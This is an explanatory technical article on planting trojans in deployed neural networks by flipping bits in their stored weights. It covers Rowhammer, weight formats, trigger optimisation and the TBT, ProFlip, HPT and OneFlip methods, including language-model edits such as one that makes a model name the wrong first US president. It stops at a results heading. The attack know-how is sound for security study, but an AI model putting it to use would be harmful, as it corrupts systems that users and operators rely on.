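# Backdoors inserted by altering a neural network's stored weights

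## How a network's weights are stored, and what a backdoor is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of learned numbers, called its weights or parameters. While the network runs, these numbers are stored in a computer's memory as bits, and anyone who can change the bits can change what the network computes. Most accidental changes either go unnoticed or make the network worse at everything. A well-chosen change can leave the network working normally on almost all inputs but make it fail on those an attacker has picked. Such a hidden change is called a backdoor, or trojan. Running a trained model on new inputs is called inference, and an attacker inserts an inference-time backdoor by changing the weights of a model that has finished training and is in use. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, put backdoors into image classifiers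 by flipping a single bit in each, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

### From a file to a running model

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, usually adds one more learned number (a bias), and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The results are the next layer's input. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one score per class, and this score is the logit. If a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of the layer before, the logit of class k is

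zₖ = wₖ₁a₁ + wₖ₂a₂ + … + wₖₙaₙ + bₖ.

A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become about 66%, 24% and 10%. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. As *Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains, an attacker who wants to force an input into class t therefore only has to make the logit of t larger than every other logit for that input.

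When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file. To run the model, a program reads the file into working memory. If the machine has a separate graphics card, the program then copies the weights into the card's own memory, whereas a graphics processor built into the main chip can read them directly from working memory (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026, *BridgeHammer*). After that, the weights stay the same, and only the inputs and intermediate results change from one request to the next.

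Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *ROBBIN* that a service typically loads a model once and answers many requests from that copy. A flip in the loaded copy therefore affects every later request until somebody reloads the model. The file on disk remains clean, so reloading it removes the flip.

### Two ways of writing a weight in bits

The effect of flipping a bit depends on the number format. Many models store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, a form of scientific notation in base two with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, or mantissa. The value is ±1.m × 2^(e − 127), where m is the mantissa and e is the number in the exponent field. The weight 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary.

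A quantised model stores its weights as small integers, often eight bits long, and a scale factor that many weights share. In two's complement, the usual code for signed integers, the top bit of an eight-bit integer counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. With a scale factor of 0.01, the integer 5 (00000101) represents a weight of 0.05.

| Format | Weight | Bit that flips | New weight |
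|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | sign | −0.75 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | highest exponent bit | about 2.55 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | second-highest mantissa bit | 0.875 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | lowest mantissa bit | about 0.75000006 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.05 (stored as 5) | top bit | −1.23 (stored as −123) |
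| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.05 (stored as 5) | next bit | 0.69 (stored as 69) |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.05 (stored as 5) | lowest bit | 0.04 (stored as 4) |

Flipping the highest exponent bit has the largest effect. This bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which covers nearly all the weights of an ordinary network, and changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625. Flipping this bit changes it to 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, while flipping a low mantissa bit adds less than 0.00001.

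Weights of magnitude 1 or more behave differently. The format reserves an exponent field of all ones for infinity and for "not a number", the code for an undefined result, and flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight from 1 up to 2 produces that field. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, use 1.5 as an example and give the result as about 3.1 × 10³⁸. This appears to be a mistake, because the flipped pattern is "not a number", which makes any sum that includes the weight undefined too.

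Lin and colleagues also describe 8-bit weights as behaving analogously. They are right about the ranking of the bits but rather misleading about how much a flip can change a weight. In the scheme of Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, the scale factor is the layer's largest weight divided by 127. Flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps, which is barely more than the layer's largest weight, so a single flip can't produce a huge weight unless it hits the scale factor. Hong and colleagues' measurements agree with this. On a digit-recognition task, storing the weights at low precision cut the share of parameters in which one flip could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth from about 50% to 1–2%. The same bound probably partly explains why *TBT*, which worked on an 8-bit model, needed 84 flips, while Li and colleagues needed one at full precision.

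### Cells, rows and pages

Working memory is mostly DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each bit has its own cell, with a tiny capacitor whose charge represents 0 or 1. The charge leaks away, so the memory system has to rewrite, or refresh, every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells are arranged in rows, and a chip has to open a whole row to read any cell in it.

The operating system places data in memory pages, usually of 4 kilobytes (32,768 bits), and a memory row typically holds two pages. One page holds 1,024 weights in 32-bit floating point or 4,096 weights of 8 bits. ResNet-20, a small image classifier on which Roy and colleagues ran many of their tests, has roughly 270,000 weights, which fill 265 pages at 32 bits per weight or 66 pages at 8 bits.

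Rowhammer is a fault in such chips. Rapid, repeated access to one row makes some cells in neighbouring rows lose charge faster than the refresh restores it, which flips their bits. This is a security problem because the program needs no permission to access those neighbouring rows. The operating system controls which addresses a program may read and write, but it cannot stop charge from leaking. A laser can also flip bits, and can target a single bit precisely, but it requires special equipment and an opened chip, while Rowhammer requires only software. However, a Rowhammer attacker cannot choose which cells are weak, because their locations depend on chance variations in manufacturing. A bit that flips along with the intended one is called a collateral flip.

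Many servers use memory with an error-correcting code (ECC). This memory stores a few extra bits, commonly eight, with each block of data, commonly 64 bits. The extra bits are computed from the data by a fixed rule, which lets the hardware locate and correct a single wrong bit in the block. The hardware can detect two wrong bits but not correct them, and three or more may go undetected.

### What researchers measure

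Most of the backdoors in this literature respond to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker adds to an input. Roy and colleagues used a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in the corner of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, so the patch covers about a tenth of each. Write f(x; w) for the answer of a network with weights w to an input x, and w′ for the altered weights. The attacker then wants

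f(x; w′) = y and f(x + δ; w′) = t,

where y is the correct class, δ the trigger and t the class the attacker has chosen. A trigger is not part of the definition of a backdoor, however. The attacker may equally choose one particular input, or all inputs of one class.

Clean accuracy is the altered model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. The attacker wants a high success rate and, as Wang and colleagues put it, clean accuracy close to that of the original model. The comparison with the original matters because a figure such as 86% sounds respectable by itself. In one of Roy and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit ResNet-20's clean accuracy fell from 91% to 86%, which means its errors increased by about half.

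The attack success rate needs a comparison too, though this is easier to overlook. An attacker usually calculates the trigger to push the network towards the chosen class, so it may work even on a network that nobody has tampered with. The trigger-only rate is the attack success rate with the trigger added and the weights unaltered. For ResNet-20, Roy and colleagues found that their trigger patch alone sent 62% of inputs to the chosen class in the 8-bit model and 49% in the 32-bit model. With the bit flips, the rates on the same memory module were 95% and 90%, so the flips added 33 and 41 percentage points.

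Without the trigger-only rate, which is the trigger's success rate on the unaltered network, a success rate of 90% could mean that the bit flips caused nearly all of the successes or hardly any. Even a trigger with no effect would score about 10% on ten equally common classes if the test images include those that already belong to the chosen class. Rakin and colleagues' measures for *TBT* include the number of flipped bits and the area of the trigger, but not the trigger-only rate. Published success rates may not be directly comparable, because their trigger-only rates may differ.

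### The usual attacker

Most papers on inference-time backdoors assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture and exact weights (white-box access), has a small set of ordinary inputs, and runs a process on the same machine as the model. They also assume the attacker had no part in training the model.

The attacker needs little data, and none of it has to come from the original training set. Rakin and colleagues allowed their attacker 128 random test images for CIFAR-10 and three batches of 256 for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The attacker uses these images to find which weights matter and to preserve the network's answers on ordinary inputs.

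Cloud customers often share a machine. Hong and colleagues assume a host with the victim's model in one virtual machine and the attacker in another. Roy and colleagues assume an attacker who lacks administrator's rights but has already been able to survey the machine's memory for weak cells, which requires much more than sharing the machine. In *BridgeHammer*, the attacker is also a separate process and cannot modify the program that serves the model.

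White-box access is the most questionable assumption. Roy and colleagues defend it by pointing to public model repositories, and Lin and colleagues make a similar argument for large language models whose developers publish the weights. This defence holds when a service runs a public model unchanged, but not when the owner keeps the weights private. For private models, Rakin and colleagues rely on earlier work on stealing such information through leaks in hardware or the supply chain. Hong and colleagues note that a company may build a private model on top of a public one and keep some of its layers, so the attacker would know those layers.

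The assumption also matters more for a backdoor than for plain sabotage, because someone inserting a backdoor must be able to predict what a change to the weights will do. In Hong and colleagues' analysis, an attacker with no knowledge of the model might still cause damage by chance with a bit flip, but cannot predict its effect.

### From sabotage to selective failure

Research on deliberate faults in network weights goes back to *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017). According to Zhao and colleagues, its method changed the network's answer for one input, either by altering a single bias or by making a set of small changes and then paring them down, so selective failure was already a goal. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to several chosen images at once and explicitly required that the answers to other images stay the same. Under equal conditions,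 their method lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on handwritten digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, while the older method lowered it by 3.86 and 2.35. They could redirect only about ten images before the networks they tested reached their limit, and they assumed an attacker could set any weight to any value, which is far more than a few bit flips allow.

Much of the work that followed aimed to destroy accuracy altogether. Networks were thought to tolerate damage. In one experiment, random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters had reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Hong and colleagues objected that an attacker looks for the worst case rather than the average one. They tested 19 image classifiers by flipping bits one at a time, exhaustively in the small models and by sampling in the large ones. In most of the models, between 40% and 50% of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip alone reduced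 accuracy by more than 10%, and every model had parameters where one flip reduced it by over 90%. Also in 2019, Rakin's group published a method of searching quantised models for the bits whose flips do the most harm. *DeepHammer* (2020) added a check against the actual memory, so that the search skipped any bit the hardware could not flip.

An operator will notice if a network suddenly gets everything wrong. *TBT*, which Rakin and colleagues posted in 2019 and presented at a conference in 2020, instead used bit flips to insert a backdoor that makes the network fail only when a trigger patch is present. Unlike with Liu's and Zhao's methods, the attacker did not have to choose in advance which images the network should get wrong, because the same patch would work on images created after the bits were flipped.

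## Why one changed weight can affect only some inputs

An altered weight can affect only some inputs because the network multiplies the weight by an activation, which varies from one input to the next. In the formula for the logit, a weight wₖⱼ adds wₖⱼ × aⱼ to the score of class k, where aⱼ is the activation that reaches the weight. If an attacker changes the weight by Δw, the score changes by Δw × aⱼ. Δw is the same for every input, but when aⱼ is close to zero, the altered weight makes almost no difference. The flipped bits cannot contain a list of images to misclassify, since the *TBT* patch also works on new images.

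### A worked example

Imagine a classifier with two classes, A and B. One activation in its second-to-last layer, which we can call a feature, measures how strongly some pattern is present in the input. Without this feature's contribution, class A scores 4.0 and class B scores 1.0. The feature has a weight of 0.70 to A and 0.75 to B. Its activation is about 0.1 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the trigger is present. Flipping the lowest exponent bit turns 0.75 into 1.5. (The weight to B and the two activations come from an illustration by Li and colleagues; the other numbers are arbitrary.)

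| Weight to B | Input | Score of A | Score of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (0.75) | ordinary | 4.0 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 4.07 | 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 1.075 | A |
| Unaltered (0.75) | with trigger | 4.0 + 0.70 × 10 = 11 | 1.0 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5 | A |
| Altered (1.5) | ordinary | 4.0 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 4.07 | 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.15 | A |
| Altered (1.5) | with trigger | 4.0 + 0.70 × 10 = 11 | 1.0 + 1.5 × 10 = 16 | B |

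The same flip adds 0.075 to B's score on an ordinary input and 7.5 when the trigger is present. On the ordinary input, A leads by about 3, so it stays ahead. A's softmax probability falls only from 95.2% to 94.9%, and a test that only counts right answers would show no change.

The trigger alone does not change the answer either, because it raises both scores. If the feature has activation a and weight w to B, then B wins when 1.0 + wa > 4.0 + 0.70a. For any w above 0.70, this means a > 3 / (w − 0.70). The activation must therefore exceed 60 with the original weight, but only 3.75 with the altered one. The trigger produces an activation of 10, so B wins only if the weight has been altered. A trigger that pushed the activation past 60 would work without a bit flip and would produce a high trigger-only rate.

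The example holds the 4.0 and 1.0 fixed, but a real trigger changes other features too. The activation of 10 is also high compared with Li and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-10, where the average output of the chosen neuron (the unit that produces the feature) is about 1.5 at most. A smaller rise is probably enough because their method looks for a trigger that raises this feature relative to all the others, which weakens the evidence for other classes.

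For a weight in an earlier layer, the altered sum passes through more layers before it reaches the scores, so its effect is no longer a simple product. But an activation of zero still cancels the change. (A convolutional layer uses the same weight at many places in an image, so there the activation has to be zero at all of them.)

### The general problem

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, wrote down the attacker's aims as an optimisation problem for a single targeted input. The same group's *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to other kinds of target. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses b′ to minimise

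Σ₍ₓ,ₜ₎ in D₁ ℓ(x, t; b′) + λ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ in D₂ ℓ(x, y; b′)

subject to d(b, b′) ≤ k, with every entry of b′ equal to 0 or 1.

The symbols have these meanings:

- b is the list of V bits that store the weights the attacker is prepared to alter, and b′ is the same list after the flips.
- D₁ is a sample of targeted inputs x, each with the label t that the attacker wants. If there is a trigger, these inputs already contain it.
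- D₂ is a sample of other inputs, each with its right label y.
- ℓ is the loss, here minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the altered network gives to the label. It is zero when the network is certain of that label and grows as the probability falls.
- λ is a positive number that sets how much weight the attacker puts on preserving the other answers.
- d(b, b′) is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the two lists differ, and k is the largest number of flips allowed.

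In the worked example, let D₁ hold one triggered input with label B and D₂ one ordinary input with label A, and set λ to 1. The flip reduces the loss on the triggered input from 2.58 to 0.007 and raises the loss on the ordinary one from 0.049 to 0.053, so the total falls from 2.63 to 0.06. Because D₂ is only a sample, a low loss on it makes it likely, but not certain, that the altered network behaves normally on inputs the attacker never tried.

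Without the restrictions on b′, this would be ordinary training, in which a developer adjusts all the weights a little at a time and uses calculus to find the direction that lowers the loss. A bit can't be adjusted slightly, and the limit k forces the attacker to choose only a few bits to flip. This makes the problem combinatorial, because the attacker must choose among sets of bits, and the number of sets grows very quickly with k. An 8-bit ResNet-20 has about 2.2 million weight bits. An attacker could conceivably try every single flip, but there are about 2.3 trillion pairs and roughly 6 × 10⁵⁶ sets of ten. The attacker also can't simply test each bit separately and take the ten best, because flips interact. Two flips that each do little may together change an input's predicted class, and two that each help may be redundant.

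Researchers therefore settle for good solutions. Many methods rank bits by how steeply the loss changes with the weight each bit belongs to. Bai and colleagues instead replaced the requirement that each entry in the list be 0 or 1 with two conditions on continuous numbers. Every entry must lie between 0 and 1, which confines the list to a cube in V dimensions, and the list must lie on the sphere through the cube's corners. Only the corners, which are the lists of zeros and ones, satisfy both conditions. Standard continuous methods then apply, though they may not find the best set of bits. In the 2022 version, the attacker designs the trigger at the same time, so the problem combines yes-or-no choices about bits with continuous choices about pixels.

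The number of flips is limited because, as Bai and colleagues point out, physical flips take time and can cause suspicious activity on the machine. But the limit, k, doesn't restrict how much each flip can change a weight.

### Why there are many weights to choose from

Large networks have many weights that ordinary inputs barely use. Part of the reason is ReLU, a common non-linear function that passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) examined a layer of 128 features in a CIFAR-10 classifier. An average image produced a non-zero value in about nine of them. For that image, the weights leading out of the other 119 or so could take any finite value without affecting the answer.

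An attacker needs more than a feature that is zero on one image, since it may be active on the next. Tyukin and colleagues also removed the neurons one at a time and compared the network's answers on 1,000 validation images. Removing any one of 85 of the 128 neurons changed no answers, and removing any one of the others changed less than 3% of them. Removing all 85 at once might still change some answers. In tests on handwritten digits, removing the neuron with the smallest outgoing weights had no effect in over 90% of networks with 400 neurons in the layer, compared with over 60% of networks with ten.

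A neuron that is often active can still be expendable because its outgoing weights are tiny, but enlarging one of those weights would do harm. A more direct test is to enlarge the weights themselves. Li and colleagues did this in the last layer of a ResNet-18 and found many weights that they could raise to between 1 and 30 with little loss of accuracy.

Modern language models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, which rarely give exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore set the smallest activations to zero on each input and measured what share they could discard while keeping 99% of the model's performance. This share tended to rise with model size and varied by task. They conclude that larger models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little. This supports the argument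 from little-used weights, but more weakly than exact zeros would, because multiplying a small activation by a huge weight can give a large result.

There is also a geometrical reason. A neuron adds up many activations, so an attacker who can rewrite all of its incoming weights can make it respond to one particular combination of them. In a space with many dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are usually close to perpendicular, and few other inputs come near the chosen combination. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, proved a bound of this kind. For a neuron that they tuned to one prompt, the probability that a random other prompt activates it is at most

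2^(−(1 + n)/2),

where n is the intrinsic dimension of the model's features. They define n from the chance that two random prompts are hard to separate in the feature space, and if we put their definition into the bound, it is simply the square root of that chance. If one pair in a million is hard to separate, at most one prompt in a thousand sets off the neuron by accident. The estimated dimension was low in early layers, where the edits were also less selective.

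The theorem covers an attacker who replaces all of a neuron's weights, which takes far more than a few bit flips. It shows that there are many changes that affect only some inputs. Experiments are needed to show whether a few bit flips can produce one of these changes.

### When the change is not selective

Ordinary inputs sometimes activate the feature too. In the worked example, the network would classify an ordinary image as B if it raised the feature above 3.75, even without the trigger. When Tyukin and colleagues added a backdoor neuron to their CIFAR-10 network, the neuron also responded to some of the validation images in seven of 20 attempts. The altered weight can also change the answer for borderline inputs that only weakly activate the feature. If A leads B by less than 0.075, an activation of 0.1 is enough, so even a well-chosen flip may slightly reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

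A weight change can also be too large to hide. If the flip hits the highest exponent bit of 0.75, B's score at an activation of 0.1 becomes about 2.55 × 10³⁷, and practically every input goes to B. The change would stay hidden only if the activation were zero or extremely close to it. The same can happen in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, because it has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format. Smaller changes can be noticeable too. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that some of the less damaging single flips make language models produce newlines or blank space unusually often, which suggests a trade-off between effect and stealth.

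At the other extreme, the change may be too small. If the attacker flips the second-highest mantissa bit instead, 0.75 becomes 0.875, and the feature has to exceed 17 before B wins. The trigger only produces a feature value of 10, which gives A a score of 11 and B a score of 9.75, so A still wins.

Finally, the trigger may not raise the feature far enough. Pixels have a limited range, and the earlier layers restrict which activations any image can produce. Tyukin and colleagues assume in their proofs that some input can bring the features close to the required values. If the best available trigger raised the feature in the example only to 3, the scores would be 6.1 for A and 5.5 for B. Li and colleagues found that making a trigger fainter has this effect. A patch picked in advance may not activate the feature behind the altered weight, so Li and colleagues choose the weight first and then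 compute a trigger to suit it.

### Which inputs an attacker can single out

The optimisation problem says nothing about what the inputs in D₁ have in common. The literature has mainly considered four kinds of subset.

| Targeted inputs | Contents of D₁ | Does the attacker alter the input? | What can set these inputs apart inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any input with a trigger | Varied inputs with the trigger added | Yes | Features that the trigger raises |
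| One class | Examples of that class | No | Features that the network uses to recognise the class |
| One exact input | That input | No | Its particular combination of activations |
| Prompts on one subject | Questions with the attacker's answers | No | Features tied to the subject's words and meaning |

A trigger gives the attacker the most freedom, because the attacker can shape the input to suit the weight. With the other subsets, the attacker has to work with the activations the network already produces. This may explain why Bai and colleagues needed more bit flips to misclassify one unmodified image than to insert a triggered backdoor, which covers any number of images. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the averages were 7.37 flips for the single image and 3.4 for the backdoor. They had expected that the single-image attack might take few flips because its aim was the most modest.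 The comparison is not exact, since the success rates were 100% for the single image and 95.63% for the backdoor.

An attack on a whole class, such as the T-BFA method from Rakin's group, can use features that the network has already learned for that class. A single image seldom has a feature that no other image shares, so an attacker targeting one image has to find a combination of features that separates it from similar images. The single target can also be a prompt, as in Sutton and colleagues' edits.

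A group of prompts is harder to separate from other inputs, because a question on the targeted subject shares words and features with many harmless ones. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) targets chosen questions rather than everything on a subject. In the paper's illustration, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States and still answers the other questions correctly. The search penalises damage to closely related questions as well as to unrelated text, because the related questions are most likely to change along with the target.

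## Choosing which bits to change for a triggered backdoor

For a triggered backdoor, the attacker has to choose both the bits to flip and the pattern to add to the input, and each choice depends on the other. Flipping a bit achieves little unless a trigger can activate the feature that the altered weight acts on, and even a strong trigger is of little use if the weights pass its effect on to the wrong class. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of flips in the best-known attacks fell from 84 to one. Better searches explain much of this fall, but some of the attacks also used triggers that fooled the unaltered network most of the time, which the number of flips does not reflect.

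### From hundreds of flips to a dozen

Rakin and colleagues altered only the last layer of their network, an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 88 million weight bits. Each weight in this layer links one feature to one class. Their method, TBT, first computes each weight's gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Among the weights that lead to the target class, the attacker picks those with the largest gradients, positive or negative, because changing them affects the loss most.

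The attacker then computes a trigger for the features behind these weights. The trigger is a square patch on an otherwise blank image, and the attacker adjusts its pixels until every chosen feature comes close to 10. If g(δ) is the list of the chosen features' activations for the patch δ, and c is a list of tens, this means minimising

‖g(δ) − c‖².

The attacker then uses gradient descent to adjust the chosen weights until the network classifies a batch of ordinary images correctly and assigns the target class to the same images when they carry the patch. The attacker compares the new 8-bit integers with the old ones to find which bits to flip. The procedure limits the number of flips only through the number of weights chosen at the start. In the published runs, each altered weight took roughly four flips.

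The run with 84 flips altered 24 weights. The network then assigned 91.9% of patched test images to the target class, but its clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.3%. To keep clean accuracy at 89.1%, Rakin and colleagues needed 413 flips in 97 weights. An operator who monitors accuracy would probably notice a drop of almost ten points, so 413 is the fairer figure for a backdoor meant to stay hidden.

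The results also varied with the target class and the position of the patch. When Rakin and colleagues altered about 150 weights, the success rate ranged from 80.8% to 99.2% across the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For the class with the lowest rate, moving the patch from the bottom right corner to the top left raised the rate to 96.4%. They suspect that the important features of different classes are in different parts of the picture.

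Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *ProFlip*, built the cost in flips into the search. Their method also begins by finding features that matter for the target class and computing a patch that raises them, but the patch has a second aim, which is to push the unaltered network towards the target class. The search then proceeds one weight at a time. Each candidate weight w gets a score

F = |∂L/∂w| × (w_max − w),

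where L is a loss that falls as the triggered images come closer to the attacker's goal and w_max is the largest magnitude among the weights of that layer. If raising the weight would increase the loss, F is zero. A weight therefore scores highly only if it has both a strong influence and room to grow. The attacker takes the weight with the highest score, tries a range of values for it, and keeps the value that best combines success on triggered images with accuracy on clean ones. The bits that differ from the original are the ones to flip. If the success rate is still too low, the attacker repeats the process with another weight.

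On an 8-bit ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, this took two rounds, with five flips in one weight and seven in another. The success rate was 97.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.3%. Chen and colleagues compare their 12 flips with TBT's 413 rather than its 84, which is reasonable because TBT with 413 flips leaves clean accuracy at about the same level as their attack. The two networks were not identical, but that can hardly explain a 34-fold difference in the number of flips.

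Chen and colleagues also found that the last layer is not always the best target. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, their search selected a bias in one of the last convolutional layers. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, TBT flipped 565 bits in the last layer of VGG-16, reached a success rate of 73.8% and lowered the network's accuracy by 25.7 points. ProFlip reached 94.5% with 20 flips and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

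The number of flips rose again when researchers attacked vision transformers. These networks cut an image into small squares and use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each square influences the others. *TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2023) reports that attacks designed for convolutional networks did poorly on them, with low clean accuracy and a low success rate. Its method ranks the squares by importance, places the trigger in whole squares, and adds an attention term to the loss. It also limits how many parameters change, to reduce the number of flips. Even so, Li and colleagues report that it needs about a hundred flips, the same order of magnitude as TBT.

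### Triggers that work without any flips

The patch in ProFlip was already quite successful before Chen and colleagues flipped any bits. It sent 51% of CIFAR-10 images to the target class on the unaltered ResNet-18 and 85% on the unaltered VGG-16. The flips added 47 percentage points on ResNet-18 but only 10 on VGG-16.

A stronger trigger can also reduce the number of flips an attack needs. With a patch that covered 6.25% of the image, the trigger-only rate was 26%, and Chen and colleagues needed 42 flips to reach 91%. With a patch that covered 11.8%, the trigger-only rate was 66%, and three flips in a single weight raised the success rate to 97%. The number of flips didn't fall steadily as the patch grew, since a 7.9% patch took eight flips and a 9.8% patch took twelve. Still, a reader can't tell from flip counts alone whether one attack had a better search than another or just a bigger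 patch.

People can see a large patch, so *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with two slight changes to the whole picture. The method, HPT, adds noise of at most 4% of the range of pixel values and moves pixels by small distances, with neighbouring pixels moving in similar ways. The attacker optimises the noise, the movements and the bit flips together, and handles the yes-or-no choices about bits with the cube and sphere described earlier. Fifteen people rated the altered pictures from 1 (obvious) to 5 (hard to notice). HPT's pictures averaged 4.0 and TBT's averaged 1.0.

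On an 8-bit ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, HPT needed 12 flips for a success rate of 94.1%, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%. This looks better than ProFlip on almost every count, but the flips added only about three percentage points to the success rate, since Bai and colleagues achieved 90.9% by optimising the noise and the movements without flipping any bits. An attacker who could alter the pictures in this way would have little reason to tamper with the memory as well. The flips mattered much more on ImageNet, where ten of them raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.2%.

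Bai and colleagues' comparison differs slightly from a trigger-only rate. They designed a trigger to work as well as possible without bit flips, rather than testing the one from the finished attack. This is a more demanding test of whether the flips are worth the effort, because an attacker who can't change the weights would not use a trigger made for altered ones.

### Why OneFlip chooses the bit first

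In TBT and ProFlip, the attacker computes a trigger and then looks for bits to match it. In OneFlip, which Li and colleagues presented in 2025, the attacker chooses the bit first and then fits the trigger to it. This order makes sense because a single flip leaves almost no freedom in how to change the weights, while a trigger can adjust 3,072 values even in a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

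Li and colleagues considered only the last layer, where a changed weight acts directly on one class's score. Its contribution to the score can be made large through either the weight or the activation it multiplies. A weight of 10 and an activation of 1.5 add 15, and so do a weight of 1.5 and an activation of 10. A large weight would be more convenient for the attacker because it raises only the target class's score, whereas a large activation raises other classes' scores too, and because it works with a weaker and therefore less visible trigger. Many last-layer weights could take a value of 10 without much loss of accuracy.

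But one bit flip can't turn an ordinary weight into 10. Nearly all weights in a trained network lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the top exponent bit of such a weight produces the enormous values described earlier, which ruin the network. Flipping any of the other seven exponent bits from 0 to 1 can at most fill the field to 01111111, or 127, which is the code for 2⁰, so the new weight's magnitude is always less than 2. A sign flip doesn't change the magnitude, and a mantissa flip can't raise a magnitude below 1 to 1 or above.

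OneFlip therefore uses a weight between 1 and 2 and leaves the trigger to produce the large activation. A weight is eligible if it is positive and exactly one of the seven lower exponent bits is 0. Flipping that bit fills the field and leaves the mantissa m alone, so the new weight is simply 1.m. The rule picks out separate bands of weights rather than one continuous range:

| Exponent field | Weight before the flip | The flip multiplies it by | Weight after the flip |
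|---|---|---|---|
| 01111110 | 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 01111101 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 4 | 1 to 2 |
| 01111011 | 0.0625 to 0.125 | 16 | 1 to 2 |
| 01110111 | about 0.004 to 0.008 | 256 | 1 to 2 |

Three more patterns satisfy the rule, but they belong to weights below about 0.00003. A weight of 0.2 falls between the bands. Its exponent field, 01111100, has two zeros in the lower seven bits, so no single flip can bring the weight into the range from 1 to 2.

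In an example that Li and colleagues published with their code, the flip changes a weight from about 0.107 to 1.707. The network's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images falls from 86.43% to 86.40%, and it classifies all the images with the trigger as the target class.

Eligible weights are common enough that an attacker can target any class. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier links 512 features to ten classes, giving 5,120 weights. Of these, 789 (about 15%) were eligible, with at least 69 for each class. In the ImageNet classifier, 57,574 of 768,000 weights (7.5%) were eligible, with at least 30 for each of the 1,000 classes.

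A flip can reduce the network's accuracy even when the weight has the right bit pattern. Li and colleagues therefore tried each eligible flip on a copy of the network and measured its accuracy on 1,024 clean images. They discarded the weight if accuracy fell by more than 0.1 percentage points, which with 1,024 images means more than one additional error.

### Fitting a trigger to the chosen weight

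Suppose the chosen weight links feature j to the target class t. A OneFlip trigger consists of a picture Δ and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The triggered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays as it is. Where the mask is 1, the trigger replaces it, and values in between mix the two. With all the network's weights fixed, the attacker chooses m and Δ to minimise

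Σₓ −log( exp(aⱼ(x′)) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ(x′)) ) + λ‖m‖₁.

Here aᵢ(x′) is the activation of feature i for the triggered image, and the first sum runs over the attacker's clean images. The fraction is a softmax over the features rather than the classes, and it is close to 1 when feature j is much more active than all the others. The second term is the size penalty. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, so it grows with the trigger's area and opacity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When Li and colleagues raised λ, the triggers became fainter but activated the feature less, and fewer pairs of weight and trigger worked.

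This objective includes neither the altered weight nor the target class, so one trigger works for every eligible weight that leads out of feature j. It can send images to different classes depending on which of these weights the attacker flips.

The scores show why. Write rₖ for everything that the other features and the bias contribute to the score of class k, and wₖⱼ for the weight from feature j to that class. The target class t beats class k when

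(wₜⱼ − wₖⱼ) · aⱼ > rₖ − rₜ.

Before the flip, wₜⱼ is one of ten or more weights of similar size, and the network tends to assign a triggered image to the class with the largest. After the flip, wₜⱼ is above 1, while the competing weights are mostly well below 1. The bracket is then positive for every other class k, so a strong enough activation of feature j by the trigger outweighs any lead class k had.

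Finally, Li and colleagues tested every remaining pair of weight and trigger on the 1,024 images and kept only those that succeeded on every image.

### OneFlip's results

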